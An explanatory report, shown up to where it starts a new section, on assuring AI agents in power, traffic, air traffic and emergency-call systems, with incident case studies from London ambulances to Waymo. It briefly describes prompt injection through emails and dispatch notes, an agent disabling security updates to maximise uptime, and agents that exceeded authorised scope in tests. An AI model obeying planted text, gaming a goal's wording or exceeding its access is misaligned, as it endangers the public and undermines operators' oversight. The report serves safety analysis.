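# Safety and assurance of AI agents that control critical infrastructure and emergency response

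## What AI agents do in infrastructure and what they change

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to interpret a situation, choose steps and carry them out through tools, without a person directing each step. Critical infrastructure means services whose failure quickly harms the public, such as electricity, water, transport, communications and emergency response. Companies and public agencies have begun using agents to prepare studies for grid engineers and answer emergency calls. Researchers and vendors also propose agents that would operate the equipment itself. Assurance means gathering enough evidence, before and during use, to justify letting such an agent act. How much evidence is enough depends on which systems the agent can access and how much it may do without a person's approval.

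### From field devices to business networks

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, sensors and controllers that monitor or change physical processes, such as the relay that opens a circuit breaker, the level sensor in a reservoir, or the traffic signal controller at a road junction. Engineers use the Purdue model, a scheme from the 1990s, to sort OT and office systems into layers, with field devices at the bottom and business networks at the top.

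The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies mapped AI uses onto these layers in December 2025. Their table, in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), mixes established uses with potential ones. In condensed form:

| Purdue level | What sits there | Example AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Supply data for training predictive models and for spotting deviations |
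| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Control systems and operator screens for one process | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management, databases of past readings | Maintenance prediction; recommendations to operators |
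| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Ordinary office IT | AI agents and language models for business workflows; threat detection across OT and IT data |

Agents appear only in the last row. CISA and its partners say that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the lower levels. An agent that retimes traffic signals or opens breakers doesn't fit this pattern, because its model would probably run near the top while its commands would take effect near the bottom. It therefore needs a path through layers that network designers have deliberately kept apart. A routine purchase can also create such a path, because some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work.

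### Fixed logic, predictive models and agents

A road junction shows how these kinds of automation differ, since cities have long automated the passage of emergency vehicles. In a technique called preemption, a fire engine or ambulance sends a request, and the signal controller stops conflicting traffic and gives the vehicle a green light. Opticom, one of the earliest commercial systems, went to Buena Park, California, in June 1966, according to SlashGear's *How Do Emergency Vehicles Get Traffic Lights To Turn Green?*.

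Classic preemption uses fixed control logic. An engineer writes the rules, and the same inputs in the same state give the same output. If a controller runs eight groups of lamps, each showing green or red, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and the engineer can mark every one as permitted or forbidden before the controller is switched on.

A trained predictive model learns its behaviour from data. SlashGear reports that in May 2026 researchers from Georgia Tech and Oak Ridge National Laboratory proposed using such a model for signal preemption. It would take vehicle locations, sensor readings and signal information and predict when each junction should start to prepare. Nobody can read the reasons for a prediction from the model as they could from a rule, but the form of the output is known, and engineers can compare the predictions with recorded arrivals.

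An agent built on a large language model (LLM) has less fixed behavior. An LLM is trained largely on text and generates responses to instructions in ordinary language. Its engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The agent observes the state of its environment, reasons about what to do, acts by issuing commands or calling tools, updates its memory with the result, and repeats these steps until a stopping condition is met. For an ambulance run, the agent might read the dispatch record, vehicle positions, road-closure notices and messages from the crew, call routing software, and then send new timings to a series of traffic signals. On the next run, it might take these steps in a different order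 or take different steps.

### Four levels of authority

Preemption systems have acted without a person for sixty years. The authority level is a scale of how much software may do without being asked, which is separate from how sophisticated the software is.

Suppose an ambulance has to pass eight signals 400 metres apart at 50 km/h. It reaches a new one about every 29 seconds. An agent that clears the route could have any of four levels of authority:

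- It advises. The agent shows a route and a timing plan to an operator in the traffic centre, who enters the changes by hand or ignores them.
- It acts after approval. The agent prepares the commands, and they go to the signals once the operator confirms.
- It acts unless vetoed. The agent announces its plan and sends the commands after, say, ten seconds if the operator has not cancelled.
- It acts alone. The commands go out at once and the operator can read about them in a log.

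Moving from approval to veto reverses what happens when the operator does nothing. If she is on the telephone, an agent that needs approval leaves the ambulance at a red light, while an agent that waits for a veto carries out its plan even if the plan is bad. The better choice depends on which failure does more harm, and that can differ between actions. The level of autonomy therefore applies to each action rather than to the agent as a whole. A city could let the same software extend a green light by five seconds on its own but require approval before it holds a cross street at red beyond the usual maximum.

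Time pressure also affects the choice. If the operator has to approve each signal separately and three ambulances are out, they must make a decision roughly every ten seconds. At that rate, an agent that "acts after approval" may be getting its approvals with little real supervision.

### What changes when the agent decides

The first change is that nobody can list in advance everything the agent might do. An agent with 20 available actions and a ten-step task has 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible sequences, even without counting the different text it could write in each command. Testing a sequence once does not show that the agent will repeat it under the same instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies say in joint guidance on agentic AI that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding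 context or changes in the environment. They also warn that an agent can satisfy the wording of a goal but defeat its purpose. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. Similarly, an agent told to keep ambulance journeys short could choose a plan that backs queues of cars across the exit of a fire station.

Errors can also accumulate over long sequences of steps, which Al-Refai and colleagues list among the problems that do not arise when a model answers only once. If each step had an independent 1% chance of an uncaught error, a 20-step task would go wrong about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). This figure is only illustrative, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes. CISA and its partners cite unreliability as the reason LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

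The agent also reads sources of unequal reliability, some of them free text. A vehicle detector under the road surface fails in a handful of known ways, and a controller can have a rule for each, but there is no such list for the ways a caller can misreport where an accident happened. Worse, an LLM takes in data and instructions through the same channel, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, the agent treats text in its inputs as an instruction when it should treat it as data. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Web pages and the agent's own tools can carry such text too. For the ambulance agent, it could come from anywhere that strangers can write, such as the notes field of a dispatch record or a public road-closure notice.

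An agent of this sort is useful because it connects systems that used to be separate, but the connection also lets an error in one system affect the others. A mistyped address in the dispatch record used to send one ambulance to the wrong street. With the agent, the same error also changes traffic signals across a district and may delay a second ambulance there. CISA and its partners list a higher risk of cascading failure, through tighter coupling of actions, among the possible effects of AI in OT. The Australian Signals Directorate describes how such a failure could spread among several agents: a small flaw in coordination makes them replan repeatedly, the extra network traffic strains the system, some parts begin to fail, and other agents accept the resulting fabricated outputs as true.

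When several sites share an AI model, one faulty update can affect all of them at once. Mechanical parts wear out at different times in different places, and a technician who misconfigures one cabinet affects only one junction. According to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*, Aurelian, whose software answers calls in Lake County, Indiana, serves more than 60 agencies that cover more than 15 million residents. If those agencies share one model, a faulty update could change how all of them handle a certain kind of call, and the change might not appear in any rule that a call-centre manager could inspect.

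An AI agent can act too fast for people to supervise and still be too slow for some control tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agentic processes can outpace human monitoring, and CISA and its partners warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also caution that AI systems may be too slow for the strict timing of some operational technology. For example, a protective relay on a power line has to act within a small fraction of a second, so a language model that needs several seconds to compose an answer can't do that job.

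Human dispatchers and operators already have most of these properties. Nobody can list their behaviour in advance either, they read free text all day, and they connect separate systems by telephone. Agents differ partly in their pace and partly in how correlated their errors are. People make mistakes one at a time and mostly different ones, colleagues in the same room notice some of them, and no update can change the habits of every dispatcher in the country overnight. The fact that a person could also get something wrong does not show that an agent is safe enough, and comparing the two requires error rates for both.

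### Hazards, safe states and other safety terms

Safety engineers have terms for such comparisons, many of them older than AI. They commonly define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, but this definition doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable.

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. For example, green lights for two crossing streams of traffic are a hazard. Whether a collision follows depends on who is driving there at the time, which the designer does not control, so engineers aim to prevent the hazard itself.

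Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control equipment responding correctly to its inputs. One functional safety device is the separate monitor in many traffic signal cabinets, which watches the lamps and switches the junction to flashing signals if it detects conflicting greens. It would keep working whatever commands an upstream agent issued, but it would not help if the agent routed an ambulance down a closed road under legal greens. In that case every component works, and the harm comes from a gap in what the designers specified. Al-Refai and colleagues connect this kind of hazard with a newer branch of standards, called safety of the intended functionality, and many of the hazards an agent introduces seem likely to fall there.

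A safe state is a condition a system can switch to without causing harm. Flashing red in all directions is close to a safe state for a single road junction, but across a whole district at rush hour it would trap ambulances, so whether a state is safe may depend on circumstances. Sometimes no safe state exists. Disconnecting an overloaded power line protects that line but shifts its load onto neighbouring lines, and an emergency call centre can't stop answering calls without causing harm.

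The operating envelope is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed, tested and approved a system. ISO 21448 uses the term operational design domain, and Al-Refai and colleagues draw three duties from it: define the domain, detect when the system has left it, and then trigger a safe fallback. The fallback controller may be simple fixed logic or a manual procedure. For the ambulance agent, the envelope might cover up to five ambulances at a time, working detectors and no evacuation in progress. Software can count ambulances, but it is much harder to detect that a crew's message means something unlike anything in the tests.

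A common-cause failure occurs when two supposedly independent protections fail for the same reason. Suppose the agent misses a closed road once in 1,000 runs, and a separate checking program also misses it once in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss it once in a million runs. If only 5% of the failures have a shared cause, such as an outdated map that both programs use, both miss it about once in 20,000 runs, which is about 50 times as often. Adding more checks that use the same map hardly lowers that rate.

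Safety and security are different properties, although several European languages use one word for both. In the definitions of CISA and its partners, safety on its own always means functional safety in the physical environment, while security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. An agent can be unsafe even when nobody is attacking it, and an attacker can steal data from a plant without creating a physical hazard. Both properties are at stake when text planted by an attacker leads an agent to move equipment. They can also conflict. Locking an account after three wrong passwords improves security, but it is unsafe if it locks out an operator who is trying to stop a pump.

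### Who lets AI act in late 2026

By early November 2026, operators and agencies had confirmed the following in live use:

| Sector | Highest authority level confirmed | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Advises | AI agents prepare grid-connection studies, outside the control room |
| Road traffic | None for an AI agent | Fixed-logic preemption acts alone |
| Air traffic | Advises | Predictive AI suggests schedule and route changes around Washington, D.C. |
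| Logistics | Not established | |
| Emergency calls | Acts alone | AI answers non-emergency lines and transfers callers |
| Emergency dispatch | None for an AI agent | People send the crews |
| Security operations | Not established | |

The level is missing for logistics and security operations because there is a lack of evidence about how much authority agents have there. This does not mean that companies in those areas restrict their agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners state that agentic systems "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors", and CISA and its partners cite autonomous defence of OT and IT systems as an enterprise-level example. Neither statement names an operator or specifies what the software may do without approval.

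In the power sector, Duke Energy's engineers use AI agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for parts of interconnection studies, the analyses a utility runs before it lets a new generator or large customer connect. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* quotes a Duke director, John Pressley, saying that engineers "make all final engineering decisions". The agents act on their own within the study files, but conventional physics-based software runs the simulations, and nothing in the system acts on live equipment. AWS, the vendor, claims that data preparation has shrunk from two weeks to hours. Real-time use is at an earlier stage. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reported in July that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators.

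Many AI projects have been announced for road traffic. Detroit's 90-day pilot lets emergency vehicles request a green light before they arrive at five junctions, according to CBS News' *Pilot program launched in Detroit to help first responders get through traffic*. This is signal preemption with newer radios, and nobody involved describes it as AI. Dubai's roads authority has a more ambitious plan to use AI to predict bottlenecks and adjust signal timings, which it forecasts will cut congestion by 10%. In November it was still connecting its signals to the control centre and expected to finish early in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (2026).

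The largest deployment by budget is in air traffic. On 21 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched SMART, a planning platform under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million, in limited operation around three Washington-area airports. It combines 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* reports that, according to the FAA, SMART cannot take control of aircraft, FAA staff review every recommendation, and the heads of local facilities can accept or reject scheduling suggestions. SMART is therefore at the advisory level, or possibly at action after approval, if accepting a suggestion also carries it out. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that its purpose is to reduce delays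 and cancellations, not to improve safety. The controllers' union told NPR that it had no part in the design, testing or implementation, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

Emergency call centres have gone furthest in adopting AI agents, which they use on non-emergency lines. The same staff usually answer emergency and non-emergency calls, so a question about opening hours can occupy someone who might be needed for a cardiac arrest. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office has used an AI service called Hyper since March 2026 on a line that receives 1,200 to 1,800 calls a day. According to Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls*, Hyper answers all callers at once, gives information and can transfer people to other agencies or the 911 queue. Norfolk, Virginia, followed at the end of September. Its emergency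 communications manager, Steven Summerlin, says in WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls* that the AI handles over 40% of non-emergency calls. Lake County's system took more than 35,000 non-emergency calls in six months, with a member of staff checking its work. Salt Lake County plans to start on 4 December, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

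In Norfolk, people still answer 911 and AI only transcribes the emergency calls. Calls that need police or firefighters go to a live operator. In WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026), Summerlin says he does not expect AI to handle emergency calls during his career. But software that answers non-emergency lines still receives some emergencies, because people ring the wrong number or describe a stroke as feeling a bit odd. The software makes the first judgement about whether a call is an emergency, and makes it alone unless the caller asks for a person. Salt Lake's director describes his system as "very sensitive" to any hint of an emergency, which is sensible while dispatchers are free to take the extra transfers. The figures the centres quote count calls handled and don't show how many callers in real danger, if any, were texted an office number.

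## Accidents and incidents: how automated decisions have failed

Case reports, unlike counts of calls handled, can show how an automated decision goes wrong if investigators trace what the software had on record at each moment, what was actually happening, and who could still have intervened. Five cases left enough evidence to do this: a London ambulance dispatch system (1992), the UK's flight-plan software (August 2023), a Cruise robotaxi (October 2023), an AI weapon detector at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland (October 2025), and Waymo's robotaxis in a San Francisco power cut (December 2025).

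The accounts differ in quality. Outside panels examined the ambulance and air traffic failures, but Cruise hired the firms that investigated its crash, and Waymo and the Baltimore County school system wrote the main accounts of their own incidents.

### A wrong picture of the world

In 1992 the London Ambulance Service took between 2,000 and 2,500 calls a day and handled them mostly on paper. Call takers filled in a form, a conveyor belt carried it across the control room, and an allocator for the incident's part of London picked an ambulance, using notes and radio reports to track the fleet. The service fell far short of national response-time standards, and its managers wanted to automate nearly the whole process. According to the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), no other emergency service in the UK had tried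 to automate as much.

In the new system, a tracking device reported each ambulance's location, and crews pressed buttons on a terminal to report each change of status. The software then proposed the nearest free ambulance. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call-taker could accept the proposal and send the ambulance. Specialist allocators handled only the remaining cases. The software's authority level was therefore action after approval.

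At 07:00 on 26 October, the service switched on the full system for all of London. The service also removed the paper records, rearranged the control room, and separated the allocators from the radio operators who had helped them correct mistakes. Staff then had little besides the software's list for locating ambulances.

That list was wrong for a growing number of vehicles. Radio black spots swallowed messages, channels clogged at shift changes, and crews under pressure pressed the wrong button or none. Some crews took a different vehicle from the one the software had assigned. The errors then fed on each other:

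1. Early in the morning there were few calls, and staff could cope with the wrong entries. As calls picked up, errors came in faster than anyone could correct them.
2. The software sent several ambulances to one incident, or sent a distant one when a nearer one was free.
3. Mismatches produced exception messages for staff to resolve. Unresolved messages produced more messages, older ones scrolled off the top of the screen, and the growing lists slowed the computer down.
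4. People waiting for an ambulance rang again. There were too few call takers, and average ringing times peaked at around ten minutes.
5. Frustrated crews probably pressed more buttons out of order and swapped more vehicles, which added new errors to the list.

The inquiry team concluded that the computer had done what its designers intended, but that the design had fatal flaws, including a need for near-perfect information. The service carried fewer patients on both 26 and 27 October than on an average day that month, so unusual demand doesn't explain the collapse.

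Staff had instructions to keep radio conversations to a minimum, and more of the computer's dispatch messages got through to the vehicles. But the service got worse, and without those conversations nobody corrected the wrong dispatches.

On the afternoon of 27 October, staff went back to a half-manual method. They took calls on the computer and printed them, then chose the ambulance by contacting the nearest station. This worked reasonably well until shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, when the computer froze. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little memory with every dispatch, and the memory had run out. The backup server didn't take over, because the supplier had set up the switchover for the paperless system and nobody had tested it with the printers. Staff listened to the voice tapes to make sure they had not lost a call, then carried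 on with pen and paper. Few calls came in at that hour, so the disruption was small.

The complete breakdown on 4 November therefore did less harm than the two days on which the computer ran as designed. Everyone could see that the system had stopped, and staff had a manual method ready. On 26 October the software kept proposing ambulances, and its wrong proposals were hard to tell from correct ones.

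### The same fault in the primary and the backup

Air traffic controllers need to know where each aircraft will enter and leave their airspace. In the UK, a program called FPRSA-R works this out from the flight plans that airlines file. It runs on two computers in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, so that one can take over if the other breaks. On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped both in about 20 seconds.

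The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly, and it complied with international standards. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reconstructs the sequence:

1. Eurocontrol, which manages air traffic flow across Europe, added extra waypoints to the plan, as it normally does.
2. FPRSA-R found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and began looking for the exit point. It rejected two candidates because neither appeared in the airline's original plan.
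3. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, so the program accepted it. But that DVL stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The program now had an aircraft that left the UK long before it arrived. It treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself, so that no false information could reach the controllers.
5. The second computer took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and disconnected itself too.

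People could still type in flight plans by hand at seven terminals, but only about 60 an hour, compared with around 800 in a normal busy hour. The controllers' system held four hours of processed data, which kept traffic moving for a while, but the data went out of date as aircraft changed speed or route. NATS (En Route), the company that runs the service, limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00 and had cut the limit to 30 by 13:00.

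Restarting the software didn't help because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue, so each new connection delivered it again and stopped the program. It was a public holiday, and the on-call engineer who could do a full restart was at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. The company did not contact the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for more than four hours. By its own estimate, the manufacturer then found the answer within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27 and the last restrictions ended at 18:03. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and cost roughly £75 million to £100 million, but nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result.

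The separate rooms and power supplies protected against hardware failure, which was the main purpose of the second computer, but not against a fault in the software both computers shared. The review panel thought the system should have set aside the plan that triggered the fault and carried on. NATS (En Route) replied that the program couldn't detect whether one plan was bad or many, so stopping and raising an alarm was the safest choice.

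In June 2024, after the panel had finished its report, the company tested the original 2018 software with the same flight plan and found another protection. A check in that version would have detected the nonsensical result and passed the plan to a person while processing continued. The manufacturer had left the check out when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS (En Route) hadn't known that it existed.

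The company estimated that a full manual fallback would need about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year. They could replace 80% of the program's capacity in the busy months, but would make more typing errors. The fallback would pay for itself if it prevented a loss of this size once every seven to nine years. The panel still accepted that it wasn't worth creating, on grounds of both safety and cost.

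### A "safe" action in the wrong place

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran into her and stopped. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before the Nissan hit her.

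The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. Clearing the lane is a sensible response to a side impact, so the car began to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (about six metres) and severely injured her, according to Fortune (2024). She survived. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, lists three errors from Exponent's report: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong.

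The protection failed because the car's choice of what to do after a crash depended entirely on how it classified the crash. One misclassification made a precaution cause a second injury. The car had already reached a safe state by stopping, but then it moved again. It had no driver who could have felt the impact and got out to look.

One possible rule is that an automated vehicle should stay put after any collision until a person has checked the scene. That would have helped this woman, but it would also leave cars standing in live traffic, sometimes in front of an ambulance. Two years later, many robotaxis stopped at once in the same city, which showed the problems that stationary vehicles can cause.

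### Many copies asking for help at once

On 20 December 2025, about a third of San Francisco lost power, according to Mission Local (2025). Traffic signals went dark on major roads, and police officers had to direct traffic. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

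Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but that a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm its choice. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But the power cut caused many cars to ask for confirmation at about the same time, which created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

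This can happen quickly. In a hypothetical fleet, ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, and the cars normally send ten a minute in total, so the workers are busy half the time. If a power cut raises the number to 40 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 requests a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait another 15 minutes.

Staffing of this kind assumes that requests are independent. If unrelated cars send an average of 100 requests for help every ten minutes, chance alone will rarely push the number above 130. A shared cause can push it higher, and more careful software can make the peak worse because each car requests help more often.

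Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) stresses that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which can cut robotaxis off from their remote staff. In Waymo's explanation, by contrast, requests reached the staff but the answers came late. More staff would shorten that delay but wouldn't help a car that has no signal.

Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a certain order, according to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school. That is hard to do if the remote-assistance system handles each car separately.

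Waymo's staff could still control the fleet as a whole. They suspended the service a little after 7 p.m., told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. The cars were back in service on Sunday afternoon. Waymo then prepared a fleet-wide software update that gives each car more information about regional power cuts, which should reduce the number of requests.

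### A correct decision that did not reach the police

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, an AI system that searches footage from more than 7,000 cameras for objects that look like guns. It sends alerts to trained safety staff, who confirm or cancel them, and has no authority to call the police. Other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for information.

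On the evening of 20 October 2025 the system produced an alert at Kenwood High School. A 16-year-old student had been holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a county councillor, gives the times:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two school safety managers and a school-safety official from the county police review it and cancel it.
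- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police then handcuffed the student at gunpoint. He told WMAR that about eight police cars had arrived (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

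The software was wrong, and human reviewers corrected it within two minutes. The reviewers included someone from the same police department that sent officers 17 minutes later. But the cancellation took effect only inside Omnilert. Once the principal reported the alert by another route, it became an ordinary report of an armed person, which officers had good reason to take seriously. *Baltimore County leaders call for review after AI gun alert*, from the news aggregator Particle News, says the principal didn't know about the cancellation. The joint statement gives no reason for the call.

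The state's inspector general for education found no bias in the detection and traced the alert to the student's hand movement, not the bag, according to The Baltimore Banner. The report called for more training. The school system and police also chose training, along with reminders that administrators should contact the head of school safety with concerns and that school officers should follow the after-hours procedure. These measures rely on people remembering a procedure in a frightening moment. A stronger fix would be for police dispatchers to check the status of an alert before they send anyone. Barring principals from calling the police altogether would be a mistake, because reviewers will sometimes cancel an alert about a real gun.

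### Five failure modes

The cases yield five failure modes. Most of the cases involve more than one:

| Failure mode | What happens | Clearest case | Also present in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong picture of the world | The software follows its rules, but its data or its interpretation do not match reality | London ambulances | Flight plans (the two DVLs), Cruise, Baltimore County |
| Common-cause failure | The primary and the backup stop for the same reason | Flight plans | |
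| "Safe" action that is unsafe in context | A default response meant to reduce risk adds to it | Cruise | Waymo (cars that waited in the road) |
| Many copies failing together | One condition makes many units ask for help at once and swamps the people who support them | Waymo | London, in part: one system flooded its operators with messages |
| Correct human judgement that does not arrive | Someone knows better, but others act without that knowledge | Baltimore County | London (crews knew where they were) |

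These incidents usually begin when a system misreads the situation, and another failure then makes the outcome worse. At Kenwood High School, the misread image would have taken three people two minutes of work if the cancellation had reached everyone. If the software had set the flight plan containing DVL aside, one person could have resolved the confusion in a few minutes at a keyboard.

The failure modes also need different remedies, which can conflict. Asking a person to confirm doubtful decisions helps when the system has misread its situation, but it also creates the queue of requests that trapped Waymo's cars. Running a second copy of the software helps when a computer breaks, but not when the software is at fault. Stopping was right for the Cruise car but wrong for a robotaxi at a dark junction. When the flight-plan computers stopped, they protected the aircraft in the air but severely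 disrupted the journeys of passengers on the ground. Engineers therefore can't treat "stop and ask a human" as the safe state for everything. For each action, they have to work out what happens if the system stops there, and if a hundred others stop at the same time.

Investigators found that the London computer had worked as designed. The air traffic panel wrote much the same about the message system that kept resending the bad flight plan and about FPRSA-R, which shut down each time the plan arrived. Testing each component against its specification would therefore have missed much of the problem. Ordinary programming mistakes also contributed to both failures. The memory fault that froze London's computer on 4 November fits none of the five modes well, so the classification is incomplete.

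### What carries over to language-model agents

The London and air traffic systems followed fixed rules, Omnilert detects objects in images, and robotaxi software drives cars. The agents that companies now propose for infrastructure would read free text and call software tools, which none of these systems did. Whether the lessons from these incidents apply to such agents depends on the failure mode.

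AI agents face almost the same danger of acting on wrong information as the 1992 software did. An agent could read a message from a crew that had taken a different ambulance and correct the list, which the 1992 software couldn't do, but it could also act on a mistaken message. In London, bad dispatches annoyed crews and callers, and their reactions made the data worse. Any agent whose decisions affect the people who supply its information can start a similar spiral, however capable it is.

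If engineers build an agent and its checker on the same AI model, both are exposed to common-cause failure, as the two flight-plan computers were. Those computers failed on the same plan every time, while a language model may fail once and succeed on the next attempt. This makes retrying more useful but the fault harder to find. The company could learn something definite by running one flight plan through its 2018 software, but a single successful rerun of an agent would prove very little. Investigators would have to repeat the task many times, using the same model version and everything the agent had read.

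Overwhelming staff is a particular risk for agents that hand difficult cases to people. Salt Lake County plans to use a call-answering AI that readily transfers callers who mention danger. On a normal day, dispatchers will get a few unnecessary transfers. In a storm, many callers will mention danger within the same hour, and the AI would transfer them just when dispatchers are busiest.

The failure at Kenwood High School hardly depends on the type of software. But agents could make such failures more common if they pass information to one another in their own words, because a cancellation then has to reach every agent and person who received some version of the alert.

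The five cases don't illustrate every danger. The accounts of them describe no outside attacker, no instructions planted in a system's data, and no program that found an unexpected way to satisfy its instructions. The London inquiry did find circumstantial evidence that some crews had damaged tracking equipment, and thought that a few had probably tried to confuse the software on purpose. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had exceeded their authorised scope during tests and entered other organisations' computer systems.

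It is still unknown whether an AI agent with authority over physical infrastructure caused an accident in 2026, and the cases in this section end in December 2025. Even an absence of accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because in the deployments that operators have confirmed, agents don't control circuit breakers, traffic signals or ambulance crews.

### The limits of case reports

Case reports explain how something failed but rarely how often. The operator of the UK flight-plan system, FPRSA-R, told the Civil Aviation Authority's panel that the system had processed over 15 million plans without encountering this situation. The vulnerable version had processed fewer, because that figure includes plans from before the 2021 rewrite, when the software would have handled the situation. Flight plans may also be the wrong unit, since a single bad one stopped all the others. Measured in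 time, the failure rate is one lost day in about five years.

The evidence on the other cases has worse gaps. Waymo's count of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how many cars got stuck or for how long. Baltimore County's officials cite useful Omnilert alerts, but without the numbers of false alerts and missed weapons, nobody can say how unusual the error at Kenwood was. Crash rates for robotaxis can be calculated from fleet records but not from an account of one crash.

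Cases also become public because something dramatic happened. The London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) covers a later failure at the same service, which by then received 1.6 million calls a year. Two reports 24 years apart don't give a failure rate, because small outages and errors that a dispatcher fixed seldom get a published inquiry. For the same reason, published reports don't show how often human correction works.

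Frequentis Comsoft agreed "with hindsight" that its designers should have kept the backup from receiving data that had already stopped the primary. Both companies argued that nobody could reasonably have found the fault in advance. But the original specification had required the software to handle duplicate waypoints, and the programmers missed this requirement.

In London, the inquiry team found it hard to understand why managers had gone ahead. By the morning of 26 October 1992, staff had filed 1,513 problem reports, of which 81 remained open. Two of these known problems were, by the service's own definition, serious enough to prevent the system from working in real operation. With a deadline to meet, managers may have thought the system was nearly finished because so few reports remained open.

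The people who know most about an accident often have reasons to tell only part of it. After the crash in San Francisco, Cruise told some regulators that its car had stopped after hitting the woman, without saying that it had then dragged her. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that staff had played or tried to play the full video in meetings with officials. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, poor connections sometimes kept officials from seeing the dragging, and Cruise's staff didn't mention it. The lawyers said the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. But IoT World Today's *Cruise under DOJ investigation following published report on self-driving taxi accident* reports that they concluded executives were preoccupied with showing that the Nissan had caused the accident.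 California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledges in a statement that this was partly because of what it had failed to disclose.

The investigation also had gaps. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had to work from a redacted version of Exponent's technical analysis. Press summaries also contain errors. Luu read five news stories about the Quinn Emanuel report and suspected that the writers of four had not read it.

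Even the London inquiry wasn't fully independent, because the South West Thames Regional Health Authority, which set it up, also managed the ambulance service. The inquiry team still criticised the authority for accepting bland assurances and never ordering a technical review.

The number of people harmed in London also remains uncertain. The Independent reported in 1993 that the ambulance service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since the breakdown. The inquiry team answered that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death, and it asked news organisations to make this clear. Both statements can be true, because a coroner may hear that an ambulance came late and still be unable to say whether the patient would have lived if it had come on time.

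## Theory: how much testing would be enough

Case reports rarely yield a failure rate, so anyone who wants one has to run the system and count its failures. The rarer the failures have to be, the longer this takes. Safety engineers have an established scale for how rare they have to be.

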